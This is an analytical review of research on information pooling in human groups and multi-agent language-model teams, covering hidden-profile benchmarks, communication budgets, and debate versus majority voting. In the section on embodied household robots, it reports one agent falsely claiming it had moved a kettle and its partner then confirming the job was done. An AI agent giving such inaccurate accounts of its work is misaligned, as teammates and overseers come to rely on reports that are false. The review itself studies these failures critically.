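Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when the facts everyone holds favour a wrong answer and the facts each person holds alone reveal the right one. Stasser and Titus introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), where they asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every student had all the facts. In the others, each student knew all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two students knew the same good points.

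Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Only 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts chose A, even though the students knew that their information might differ. Talking often made things worse. When the facts were divided to favour B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons: people tend to argue for the option they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up, compared with 76% for a fact that all four know (1 − 0.7⁴).

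In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) also found that groups talked more about shared facts, but that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. In *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) summarise a review of 65 such studies, in which pooling unshared facts correlated with decision quality at 0.56. They also cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail even if they exchanged every fact, because people favour evidence for their first choice. It is therefore worth recording separately which private facts came up and whether the group used them.

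### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the hidden profile into a benchmark of 65 tasks called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town's residents. All of them know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town offers shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one other fact:

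- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A large fire is blocking the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out West City, and the truck and the fire together rule out East Town. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway.

Li and colleagues wrote three tasks by hand, adapted five from human studies and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept only the 57 generated tasks on which GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share, before any discussion.

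Across 15 models, teams averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best team score, at 67.1%. People also struggled on the three handwritten tasks, where their accuracy was 12.5% before discussion, 38.5% after it and 60.4% with full information. They achieved 54% of the possible gain. GPT-4.1 achieved 31%, going from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with full information.

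These scores depend on whether agents change their minds as well as on whether they exchange information. Random guessing in the evacuation task would be right a third of the time, but the shared facts lead most agents to a wrong answer at first. To answer correctly, those agents have to hear the missing facts and abandon their first choice.

To see which of these was harder, Li and colleagues tried several changes on 18 of the tasks:

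| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and doubts, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents nearly always chose correctly once all the facts were in the conversation. The main problem was getting them to share those facts, and instructions only partly solved it. In a separate test on three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy from 23.3% to 46.7%. Adding one agent told to disagree raised it to 49.2%, but the same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%.

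The scores for ordinary discussion in the table look too low. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 66.7% on those three tasks, which seem to be among the 18. If so, it would score 11% on the 18 even if it failed the other 15, but its reported baseline is 4.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55.0% on the full benchmark, so exchanging facts before deciding may have added closer to 18 points than 55. GPT-4.1's gain is better supported, because its average on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks was only 32.1%.

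Li and colleagues also report that larger teams do worse, with accuracy falling from 51.4% for three agents to 2.3% for seven. But teams of six did better than teams of five. Each team size also had different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four.

The models in that study are now old, but the gap remains in newer ones. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 43.1% after ordinary discussion and 95.4% with full information. They then added a controller that decides after each message whether to request new evidence, challenge the leading answer or bring in a quiet agent. With the best version of the controller, the team scored 100%.

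A team can therefore beat the full-information baseline, perhaps because a single agent given everything at once can overlook something. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the baseline and controller scores may cover different tasks. The baseline scores are all multiples of 1/195, which fits three runs of 65 tasks, while the controller's scores are multiples of 1/45. On a separate set of group-travel tasks, agents with all the facts averaged 36.6%, compared with 49.8% for teams after ordinary discussion. Those tasks are a poor test of exchange because having the information wasn't enough to solve them.

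### More turns with the same budget

An agent can easily state every fact it has at the start if it has only one sentence to share, but this is impractical if it has a photograph or a large table. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) built games around this kind of private information in *MT-PINGEVAL*. In one, the players each see a different position from the same chess game and have to work out which came earlier. In another, one player describes a photograph and the other picks it out of six.

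Each player had a budget of 128 tokens, and the researchers divided the conversation into 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Players with more turns could always send the same message in smaller pieces, so extra turns shouldn't lower the score, and should raise it if players use what they hear to decide what to say next.

Most scores stayed level or fell when the agents were allowed more turns. In a game that required answering a question about two images, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 61.5% with a limit of 2 turns to 58.8% with a limit of 16. Without reasoning, it improved from 53.2% to 59.3%. In the photograph game, every model did worse with a higher limit, mainly because the players stopped too soon. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than 4 of its 16 allowed turns on average.

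Scores rose substantially in only one game, where two players each have a table of people and have to find the one person in both. Even there, the players were often just guessing. With 16 turns, a program that proposed a random person each turn beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. More turns allow more guesses, so a rising score doesn't show that players are using each other's answers.

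People playing a similar photograph game succeeded 86–91% of the time, more often than any of the models. They had 12 distractor images, but no word limit and no "no match" option. Eisenstein and colleagues also conclude that people were more efficient, but this is less certain. People used about 60 words per game in total, or nearly 80 tokens at the study's conversion rate. The models nearly always used fewer than 50 tokens per player, so their total could be higher or lower than 80.

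### Three requirements for useful messages

More turns can help only when what one agent should say depends on what the other knows. Chu and Shen studied when this is the case, using tasks simple enough that they could calculate the best possible prediction. They set out three requirements:

- Sufficiency: the form of the message preserves the information needed for the answer.
- Selection: the sender chooses the relevant facts and sends them.
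- Utilization: the receiver draws the right conclusion from what arrives.

In most of the experiments, agents chose facts by their identifiers, and software copied the values into a message, so a sender could leave out a fact but not misstate it. A final agent, the reader, then made the prediction. The table gives the main results for Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters.

| Requirement | Comparison | Correct answers |
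|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Sending probabilities, then sending the facts | 44 of 60, then 60 of 60 |
| Selection | Sending entries without knowing the question, then asking first | 74 of 100, then 100 of 100 |
| Utilization | Reading a complete table with 4,096 tokens for reasoning, then with 32,768 | 22 of 25, then 25 of 25 |

### How honest forecasts lose information

In Chu and Shen's connector example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and the other knows which was delivered. The order and the delivery are independent, and both types are equally likely, so each agent always reports a 50% probability that they match. Because the reports never vary, they convey no information, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains about whether they match. Knowing both the order and the delivery would leave none.

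Chu and Shen call the difference the reporting loss:

reporting loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P)

Y is the answer, S is what everyone knows, P is the exact probabilities the agents report, and U is everything they observed privately. For the connectors, the loss is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Better forecasting can't reduce it, because both forecasts are already correct.

The reporting loss depends on how common each type is. Suppose that 80% of orders and 80% of deliveries are type 1. An agent that sees type 1 then reports an 80% chance of a match, and one that sees type 2 reports 20%. A reader who knows these rates can work out both types from the reports, so the reporting loss is zero. But the reader has to decode the reports instead of averaging them, because two reports of 20% mean that both connectors are type 2 and certainly match.

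The 60 test cases used a harder version, in which the product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. Both Qwen models reported exactly the right probabilities, but combining them gave only 44 correct answers. Always answering "incompatible" would score about the same, since 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible. No other way of combining the reports would raise the expected accuracy, because the reports don't show whether the connectors match, and so the chance that the product is compatible, given the reports, never exceeds 1/2.

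Probabilities are sufficient in other tasks. In one, three agents each have a sensor that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty, and all of them see the result of a shared inspection. The sensors err independently, so the reports can be combined exactly by multiplying their odds and removing the repeated evidence:

joint odds = (O₁ × O₂ × O₃) / O_S²

O₁, O₂ and O₃ are the odds the agents report, and O_S is the odds from the inspection alone. If the inspection is 75% reliable and indicates a fault, O_S is 3 to 1. An agent whose sensor also indicates a fault reports 7 to 1, or 87.5%. If all three sensors indicate a fault, the joint odds are 7³ / 3² = 38 to 1, or 97.4%. Averaging the reports would give 87.5%, which is too low. Multiplying the reported odds without dividing by 3² would count the inspection three times and give 99.7%.

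The formula recovered the best possible prediction in all 32 combinations of readings. Chu and Shen also varied the reporting loss across nine versions of another task. For the larger Qwen model, the observed loss from sending probabilities was always within 0.03 bits of the calculated loss. The smaller, 9-billion-parameter model deviated more because it misjudged probabilities and misread facts.

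### When asking first helps

In the lookup task, one agent has a table of yes-or-no entries, and another knows which entry matters. If the table holder has to speak first, it needs about one bit for every entry. There are 2⁶⁴ possible tables with 64 entries, so with fewer than 64 bits, at least two tables must produce the same message. Those tables differ in at least one entry, and if that entry is the one that matters, the other agent can't tell which answer is right. The tables in the experiment always had equal numbers of yes and no entries, which reduces the requirement to about 61 bits. If the other agent asks first, it can specify one of 64 entries with 6 bits, and the table holder can answer with 1 bit.

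Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of 16 or 64 entries and had a second agent, the reader, answer questions about it, with a limit of 64 tokens for all messages. When the table holder didn't know the question and chose entries by a fixed rule, it could send only seven, which included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The reader had to guess in the rest and answered 74 correctly overall. When the reader asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly. As a control, Chu and Shen told the table holder the question in advance. The reader then answered all 100 correctly whether or not it asked first, so the advantage of asking came from revealing what the reader needed.

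The models were worse than the fixed rule at choosing entries blind. They sent fewer entries than would fit, and the right entry reached the reader in only 19 cases with the larger model and 10 with the smaller one.

The advantage of asking first also depended on the format. Each entry in the original messages had its own label, so a 64-entry table took 460 tokens. When software packed four entries into each character, the table and the question fit into 33 tokens or fewer, and the reader answered all 50 test cases without anyone asking first. Asking first reduced the message tokens from 61 to 28, but it required three model calls instead of one, which raised the total tokens processed from about 4,700 to 12,200 for the larger model. A team should therefore check whether it can send everything compactly before it has agents ask first.

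### Finding the step that failed

For each wrong answer, Chu and Shen checked whether the necessary facts had reached the reader. In the test with 1,024 entries, all of those facts had arrived, so the three errors occurred because the reader failed to use them. Three errors in 25 is a small number, but the reader answered every question correctly when it had more room to reason, which supports this explanation.

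Other errors that looked like poor reasoning came from missing messages. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, answered 35 of 50 lookup questions correctly when the other agent was supposed to ask first, and 37 without that step. But in 32 of the 50 conversations, the question never reached the table holder. In all 16 cases where both the question and the right entry reached the reader, the answer was correct. The smaller Qwen model also sometimes failed to send the question, and its reader usually guessed with complete certainty instead of reporting 50%.

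The larger Qwen model answered all 60 compatibility cases correctly when agents chose facts separately, but only 53 when they spoke in turn. In each of the seven errors, the reader lacked a fact it needed, largely because the experiment's rules advised the first speaker to send at most two facts when it had three relevant ones. Someone comparing only the final scores could have concluded that discussion confuses agents.

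### Tracking what each agent has seen

In these tasks, agents learn private facts only from messages. Agents that explore can also find things out for themselves, so the division of knowledge changes as they work. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, tracked these changes for two simulated household robots that start in different rooms. The software keeps a record of the objects, furniture and rooms each robot has seen, and compares it with the ones they mention. The main measures are:

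- Observation convergence is the number of things both robots have seen, divided by the number that at least one has seen.
- Belief convergence is calculated in the same way, but counts anything a robot's partner has mentioned to it as if it had seen it.
- Information novelty is the share of things mentioned in a message that the sender has seen and the receiver hasn't.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlled the robots, they completed 70.6% of tasks without messages, 52.9% when sending a message used up a turn to act, and 41.2% when it didn't. But they duplicated each other's actions far less often when they could talk. They chose the same action on the same target in 94.1% of joint decisions without messages, compared with 1.5% when messages used up a turn.

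In that condition, only 12% of the things the robots mentioned were known to the sender and new to the receiver. Another 66% were things neither robot had seen. Belief convergence was 0.15 lower than observation convergence with all mentions counted, but 0.19 higher without the things neither robot had seen. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that invented or assumed objects cancelled out the benefit of talking.

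In one of their examples, a robot falsely reported at the start that it had moved a kettle to the entryway. Its partner looked for the kettle, failed to find it, and then confirmed that the job was done. The robots based the rest of their plan on this claim and completed none of the task, although they had completed 83% of it without talking.

But the 66% figure also includes requests that may be useful, such as asking a partner to look for a lamp neither robot has seen, so it isn't a rate of false statements. The measure of belief convergence adds a mentioned object to the receiver's beliefs but not to the sender's. The first mention of an unseen object therefore makes the robots' beliefs appear further apart, until the receiver mentions it back or the sender sees it. The record of what the robots had seen may also be incomplete. In one successful task, a robot reported that two toys were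 next to each other on a counter, but the software listed one of those three things as unseen by both robots.

### Work with no list of who knows what

Chu and Shen's results are the clearest because their tasks are artificial. They generated the facts from known probabilities, and an agent couldn't misquote a fact or bury it in a long reply. They tested small models, and a stronger one might read the 1,024-entry table without extra room to reason. But it would lose just as much information by reporting only a probability, because that loss doesn't depend on the model.

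In real work, nobody has a list of which agent knows what. Agents' files overlap and contain errors, and it may not be clear which facts mattered until the job is over. One substitute for the full-information baseline is to give a single agent all the team's files and logs afterwards and see whether it finds a better answer. However, the material may not fit in one context window, or the agent may miss something important in it.

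An experimenter can also control one fact within a real job by leaving a necessary document with only one agent, confirming that the others fail without it, and then checking whether its contents reach them and change what they do. This measures the exchange of only one fact, but doesn't require a complete account of what every agent knows. The experimenter should avoid telling the agents that a document is missing, since even a general warning that their information differed raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three HiddenBench tasks to 36.7%.

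## What the measures show about multi-agent debate

All the agents in a multi-agent debate see the same question, so none of them has private information. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing about a mathematics problem from its peers, because the answer already follows from the question. Real models make mistakes and forget facts, so they can still learn from a peer's message, even if they learn only that another attempt led to a different answer.

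When the debaters are copies of one model, each of them could have written the others' messages, so reading four copies' answers is much like sampling four more answers from the receiver. A developer can get the same answers without a conversation by running the model several times, and then choose the most common one. This method, called majority voting or self-consistency, is the main baseline for debate.

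Du and colleagues argued for debate in 2023 because they expected agents to catch each other's errors and bring different lines of reasoning. They reported gains over a single model on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites their finding that debate helped most when the first answers were diverse and wrong in different ways. But a gain over a single model doesn't show that the messages helped, because a debate also produces several answers to choose from.

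### Debate against a simple vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated these two effects in *Debate or Vote*. They had five copies of a model answer each question and took a vote before any debate. They then ran up to five rounds of debate and took another vote. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. The table shows average accuracy, with results for two, three and five rounds of debate.

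| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, every agent reads all the others | 73.8, 71.1, 70.5% | 69.3, 67.9, 67.6% |
| Debate, each agent reads only some of the others | 73.3, 72.2, 71.6% | 69.9, 67.9, 67.5% |
| Debate through a central agent | 65.5, 66.1, 66.7% | 60.9, 60.5, 56.7% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote had the best average for both models, although it used five answers per question and a two-round debate used 15. For Qwen, the vote's whole advantage came from the two mathematics benchmarks. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99%, while the two-round debate in which every agent read all the others' answers scored 76%. On the other five benchmarks, that debate averaged about a point higher than the vote. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, the vote and the debates differed by at most about 1.5 points.

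Choi and colleagues also show why earlier studies may have favoured debate. When they extracted answers to school mathematics problems with Du and colleagues' method, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. That method marked many correct answers as wrong because it failed to find them in the text. When Choi and colleagues instead told agents to state the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

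### Why talking may leave accuracy unchanged

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent chooses each answer with probability proportional to its weight. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight.

Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then hears from two peers that are each right 60% of the time.

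| Peers' answers | Chance | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 36% | 5/7 |
| One right, one wrong | 48% | 4/7 |
| Both wrong | 16% | 3/7 |

On average, 1.2 of the two peers are right, so the agent's expected belief is (3 + 1.2) / (5 + 2), which is still 0.6. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A particular debate may move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but these changes cancel out on average. In Choi and colleagues' version, agents also count their own previous answers, which doesn't change the result.

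A vote can still be more accurate than the average agent. If three agents like this one vote before talking, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each first hears the other two and then answers again, the majority is right 64.5% of the time. The individual agents are as accurate as before, but they now share each other's mistakes, which makes the vote slightly less accurate.

As evidence for the model, Choi and colleagues show that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level over five rounds, although Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The accuracy curves also leave out the effect of the first exchange, because they start at round 1, which in the study's notation comes after the agents have read each other's first answers. Qwen agents averaged 54.0% on arithmetic in that round, compared with 81.4% for one agent answering alone. The first exchange therefore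 seems to have lowered accuracy, although some of the drop may come from agents failing to state their answers in the required format.

### What breaks the assumptions

The proof assumes that each agent's belief in the right answer matches the average belief of the agents it listens to. It also gives every answer equal weight, whatever argument comes with it. Several things can break these assumptions.

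Private facts, as in HiddenBench, are the clearest case, because agents that pool them can reach an answer that no agent would have given alone.

Different models can start a debate with better answers between them without gaining anything from the discussion itself. Suppose an agent with a belief of 0.6 hears from two stronger agents, each with weights of 4 and 1, who are right 80% of the time. Its expected belief rises to 4.6/7, or 0.66. But each stronger agent hears from one strong peer and one weak one, so its expected belief falls from 0.80 to 5.4/7, or 0.77. The group's average remains 0.73. Choi and colleagues prove that this average is a martingale, meaning that discussion doesn't change its expected value, when all the agents hear each other and their weights have the same total.

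The average improves if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. In the first example, suppose a right answer adds 2 to the agent's weights because its argument is easy to check, while a wrong answer still adds 1. The agent's expected belief then rises from 0.6 to about 0.65. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that report their confidence. If confidence tends to be higher for right answers, and agents give more weight to confident peers, belief in the right answer tends to rise.

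Choi and colleagues tested the most favourable case by locking in each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's score on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires knowing the right answers, so they also tried having agents keep or copy the majority's answer. After two rounds, that raised the average across the benchmarks from 73.3% to about 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% for voting without debate.

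The martingale result therefore describes agents that count answers and doesn't cover what they could learn by following an argument. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with work by Hu and colleagues (2025), who model debate as inference about an underlying concept and prove that debate can beat voting under certain conditions. Experiments are needed to determine which model fits better.

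### Scoring a debate

A fair test of debate has four steps:

1. Record every agent's answer before it reads any messages, and take a vote.
2. After each round, count the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.
3. Run the same agents without messages. In one control, spend the same amount of computation on independent answers and a vote. In another, have each agent revise its own answer alone.
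4. Compare the final scores on the same questions.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the gain over the initial vote into three parts:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions where at least one agent starts with the right answer but the vote is wrong, and R is the share of these the debate recovers. N is the share of questions where no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the share of these the debate solves. V is the share of questions the vote gets right, and L is the share of these the debate gets wrong.

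Suppose a vote among the agents gets 70 of 100 questions right. At least one agent is right on 15 of the other 30, and no agent is right on the remaining 15. If debate corrects six of the questions that some agent had right and one that no agent had right, but changes four of the vote's 70 right answers to wrong ones, the gain over the vote is 6 + 1 − 4, or three points.

A large H doesn't necessarily mean the group had useful knowledge. If ten agents guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 94% of the time. An agent that happened to guess correctly has no good argument to offer the others.

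Rates of change can also mislead, because one is a share of wrong answers and the other a share of right ones. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports that Qwen agents on hard multiple-choice questions corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of right ones. At these rates, a round of debate lowers accuracy whenever more than about 59% of agents start out right, even though the correction rate is higher. If 65% start out right, for example, 8.4% of all answers go from right to wrong and only 6.6% from wrong to right. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the final vote for the poor results of teams whose agents seemed to improve, but the different denominators may explain part of the discrepancy.

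Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, avoid this problem by reporting changes as shares of all answers. Debate changed 7.6% of answers from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong, a net gain of 3.6 points. They tested 23 small open models and compared three-round debates among three agents with a vote on nine independent answers.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote on nine answers |
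|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Agents seem to have improved during these debates, contrary to the strict martingale model, but voting did about as well without any messages. Most of the benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed level through five rounds. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because agents have to read each other's answers. Debate would have compared less favorably if the comparison had matched total tokens instead of the number of answers.

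Ferreira and colleagues also found that debate can look worse than it is when a long debate fills a model's context window. The model then has no room to answer, and the scoring software counts the empty answer as wrong. In one comparison, debate scored 1.84 points lower than voting, but the difference shrank to 0.06 points when they reran the affected debates with a larger window.

### Conformity

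An agent may change its answer because a peer's argument convinced it, because most of its peers disagree with it, or because it would have changed its mind anyway. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried to distinguish these causes by running teams of ten agents with two controls. In one control, agents revised their answers alone. In the other, they read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, much as experimenters test whether an agent listens by giving it messages from another example. All the teams chose their final answer by vote.

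| Model and test | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral, mathematics | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama, mathematics | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, academic questions | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral, academic questions | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama, academic questions | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate never had the highest score, and it beat unrelated reasoning only once. On the mathematics test, Ministral agents abandoned 70% of their right answers after reading their peers' reasoning. However, the agents saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, which may have cut off the part they needed to check it. The models also have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and stronger models might handle the extra text better.

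Debate made agents agree more often, but they also tended to agree without talking. On the academic questions, 90.1% of Qwen agents shared the most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after revising their answers alone. The difference of about eight points is a better measure of peer influence than the 90.1%.

The study's main conformity figure is harder to accept. The study reports that Qwen agents abandoned their own reasoning to adopt the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, but they gave up only 12.9% of their right answers. If about 60% of agents were right before a round, only about 48% of all agents would have changed their answers even if every wrong agent did. The 85.5% must therefore include agents that already held the most common answer.

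A stricter measure would count only agents that disagreed with the majority and then switched to its answer. It would also subtract the switches that happen when agents revise alone, and report separately whether the majority was right. Following a majority that is usually right can be sensible, so conformity is a problem mainly when agents give up right answers.

Telling agents to care about being right may not stop them from switching to wrong answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt promised agents a payoff for correct answers. This didn't significantly reduce changes from right to wrong, and in many cases they became more common. In Gong and colleagues' edited drafts, a wrong conclusion sometimes misled the receiver even when most of the reasoning still supported the right answer.

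### Measuring the process

Many debates concern questions with no agreed answer, so researchers can't count how often agents change to a right or wrong one. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures of the discussion itself. Each agent states its position in every round on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a language model rates the quality of the agent's reasoning from 0 to 1.

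- Engagement is the average change in position from one round to the next, with each change multiplied by the quality of the reasoning. If one of three agents moves from −1 to 1 with a quality of 0.8 and the others don't move, engagement for that step is (0.8 × 2) / 3, or 0.53.
- Responsiveness measures how often an agent moves closer to the rest of the group's previous position, again adjusted for quality.
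- Influence asymmetry measures whether the others keep moving towards the same agent. It equals 1 − H(p) / log A, where p is each agent's share of the total influence, H is entropy and A is the number of agents. It is 0 when influence is equal and 1 when one agent has all of it.
- Balance measures whether agreement develops gradually. It equals (1 − C_max / C_total) × (1 − V / (T − 2)), where C_total is the total fall in disagreement, C_max is the largest fall in one round, V is the number of times disagreement changes direction, and T is the number of rounds. Disagreement that falls by equal amounts in four steps gives a score of 0.75, while a fall that happens all at once gives 0.

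For questions with fixed options, the measures use changes in agents' answers instead of distances. Pitre and colleagues checked each measure by telling agents to misbehave in a particular way. For example, engagement fell by 81% when agents refused to change their positions, and the score for equal influence fell by 83% when one agent dominated.

People then chose the better of two debates in 60 pairs about city planning and 60 about politics. The average of the four measures matched the majority's choice in 70–75% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. A language model acting as judge matched it in 56–63%. Length, number of rounds and whether the agents reached consensus each matched it in 48–57%, little better than chance.

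This is good evidence against using length or consensus to judge quality, but weaker evidence that the four measures detect good deliberation. The instructions told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are close to what the measures calculate. With only 60 pairs, a figure such as 75% also has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

On 100 multiple-choice questions, the average measure correlated at 0.52–0.57 with whether the final answer was right. When the first majority was wrong, debates with high process scores recovered the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a group can't recover from a wrong majority unless some agents change their answers, and those changes raise engagement.

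The measures can also reward the wrong behaviour. An agent that is right from the start and holds its position scores zero for engagement, while one that drops a right answer for a more popular wrong one counts as responsive. Balance penalises agents that settle a question in one exchange, although Ferreira and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit occurred in the first exchange. Pitre and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off or fell at the highest values of several measures. The measures are therefore best for finding debates to inspect, and are poor targets for training agents.

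### Similar wording and convincing transcripts

Agents can come to use more similar wording without understanding each other better. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) ran 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models chose a short label for the theme of an online comment. The labels generally shared more wording after more rounds. With one prompt, average overlap between five models rose from 0.62 in one-round discussions to 0.71 in five-round ones, on a scale where 1 means identical.

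Parfenova and colleagues also estimated how many independent dimensions it takes to describe the variation in the labels' meanings. This number fell in groups of three and five, mostly after the first exchange, which means their labels came to cover a narrower range of ideas. It changed little in pairs. The researchers say their analysis can't distinguish shared understanding from copying, since it uses only the models' outputs. One way to tell the two apart would be to give each agent a new comment after the discussion and see whether they apply the agreed label in the same way.

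Expressions of agreement and disagreement are no more reliable. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions. The tone requested in the prompt largely determined how much agents said they agreed. They said they strongly agreed in 71–96% of replies when the prompt asked for a friendly tone and in 10–19% when it asked for a hostile one. Yet an agent's final choice was the same as its first in at least 92% of comparisons.

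An exception was when an agent met mild disagreement and replied that it strongly agreed. It then switched its choice in 55–100% of cases, depending on the team. Some agents also became less sure of their reasons while keeping their choice. After an argument from a peer, Qwen3.8's most likely rating of its own earlier statement fell from complete agreement to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases. Qian used questions with no right answer, so the results don't show whether agents should have changed their minds.

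A debate can also contain proposals, objections and replies without anyone giving a good reason. In *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026) studied a team of five agents that graded 72 school essays on a six-point scale. One agent proposed a score, two supplied evidence and reasoning, one could object, and a judge decided. People labelled each turn, and the researchers compared which labels occurred together in the same debate. When the final score was right, agents tended to justify their claims with the grading criteria. When it was wrong, they more often proposed, challenged and defended scores without using the criteria to justify them.

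The researchers then told the agents to cite the criteria. The number of turns containing a justification rose from 52 to 225, and the share of correct scores rose from 27.8% to 40.3%. The new prompts corrected 17 essay scores but made eight correct ones wrong, so the improvement could still be partly luck. It also became almost impossible to tell the right debates from the wrong ones by their labels, because justification had been a useful sign only when agents offered it unprompted. Khatri and colleagues had no single-agent baseline, so their results don't show whether debate helped. In masking experiments, Chun and Ahmed removed reasoning or checks from debaters' messages, but the results left it unclear which kinds of content improve answers.

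### The best evidence for debate

The strongest recent results come from debates where some agents have a correct answer that a vote would miss and the others can recognise it as correct. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) analyses 1,754 debates between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The majority was right in 74.3% of them, and a minority was right in another 10.0%. Better use of those minority answers could add at most ten percentage points to accuracy, and perhaps less, because some of the minorities may have been guessing.

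Zhao and colleagues found that debate scored higher than voting when both used the same number of generated answers. Across eight sets of questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with debate and 71.6% with a vote on 20 answers. Most of the difference came from one set of 60 questions about morality, where debate scored 50% and voting scored 30%. Without that set, the averages were 78.3% and 77.5%. Qwen2.5-3B, an older and slightly smaller model, did not improve during debate, so the benefit may depend on how well a model can judge an argument.

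They then tested that ability directly by keeping the candidate answers the same and changing only the evidence that peers gave for them. Correct evidence changed both the model's probabilities and its final decisions, but would not have affected an agent that only counted answers. They also built teams from slightly altered copies of a model, choosing copies that solved different questions. These teams raised average accuracy further, and discussion raised it more than giving the same model the initial answers and asking it to decide.

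Mixing different models has had less consistent results. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. But across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 1.0 point lower than voting on the same number of answers from the same models. Debate significantly beat voting in only one arrangement, in which four different models and a second copy of the weakest answered academic questions. The margin was 2.8 points, and this result could be due to chance because they tested many arrangements.

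Training may help agents make better use of what they read. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares models trained with and without peers' messages in their context. Training with the messages raised individual accuracy after debate in seven of eight cases, but before debate in only five. In one mathematics case, it raised the accuracy of the final vote from 57.2% to 60.8%. These results compare two ways of preparing models for debate, so they don't show that the trained models would beat a vote with an equal budget.

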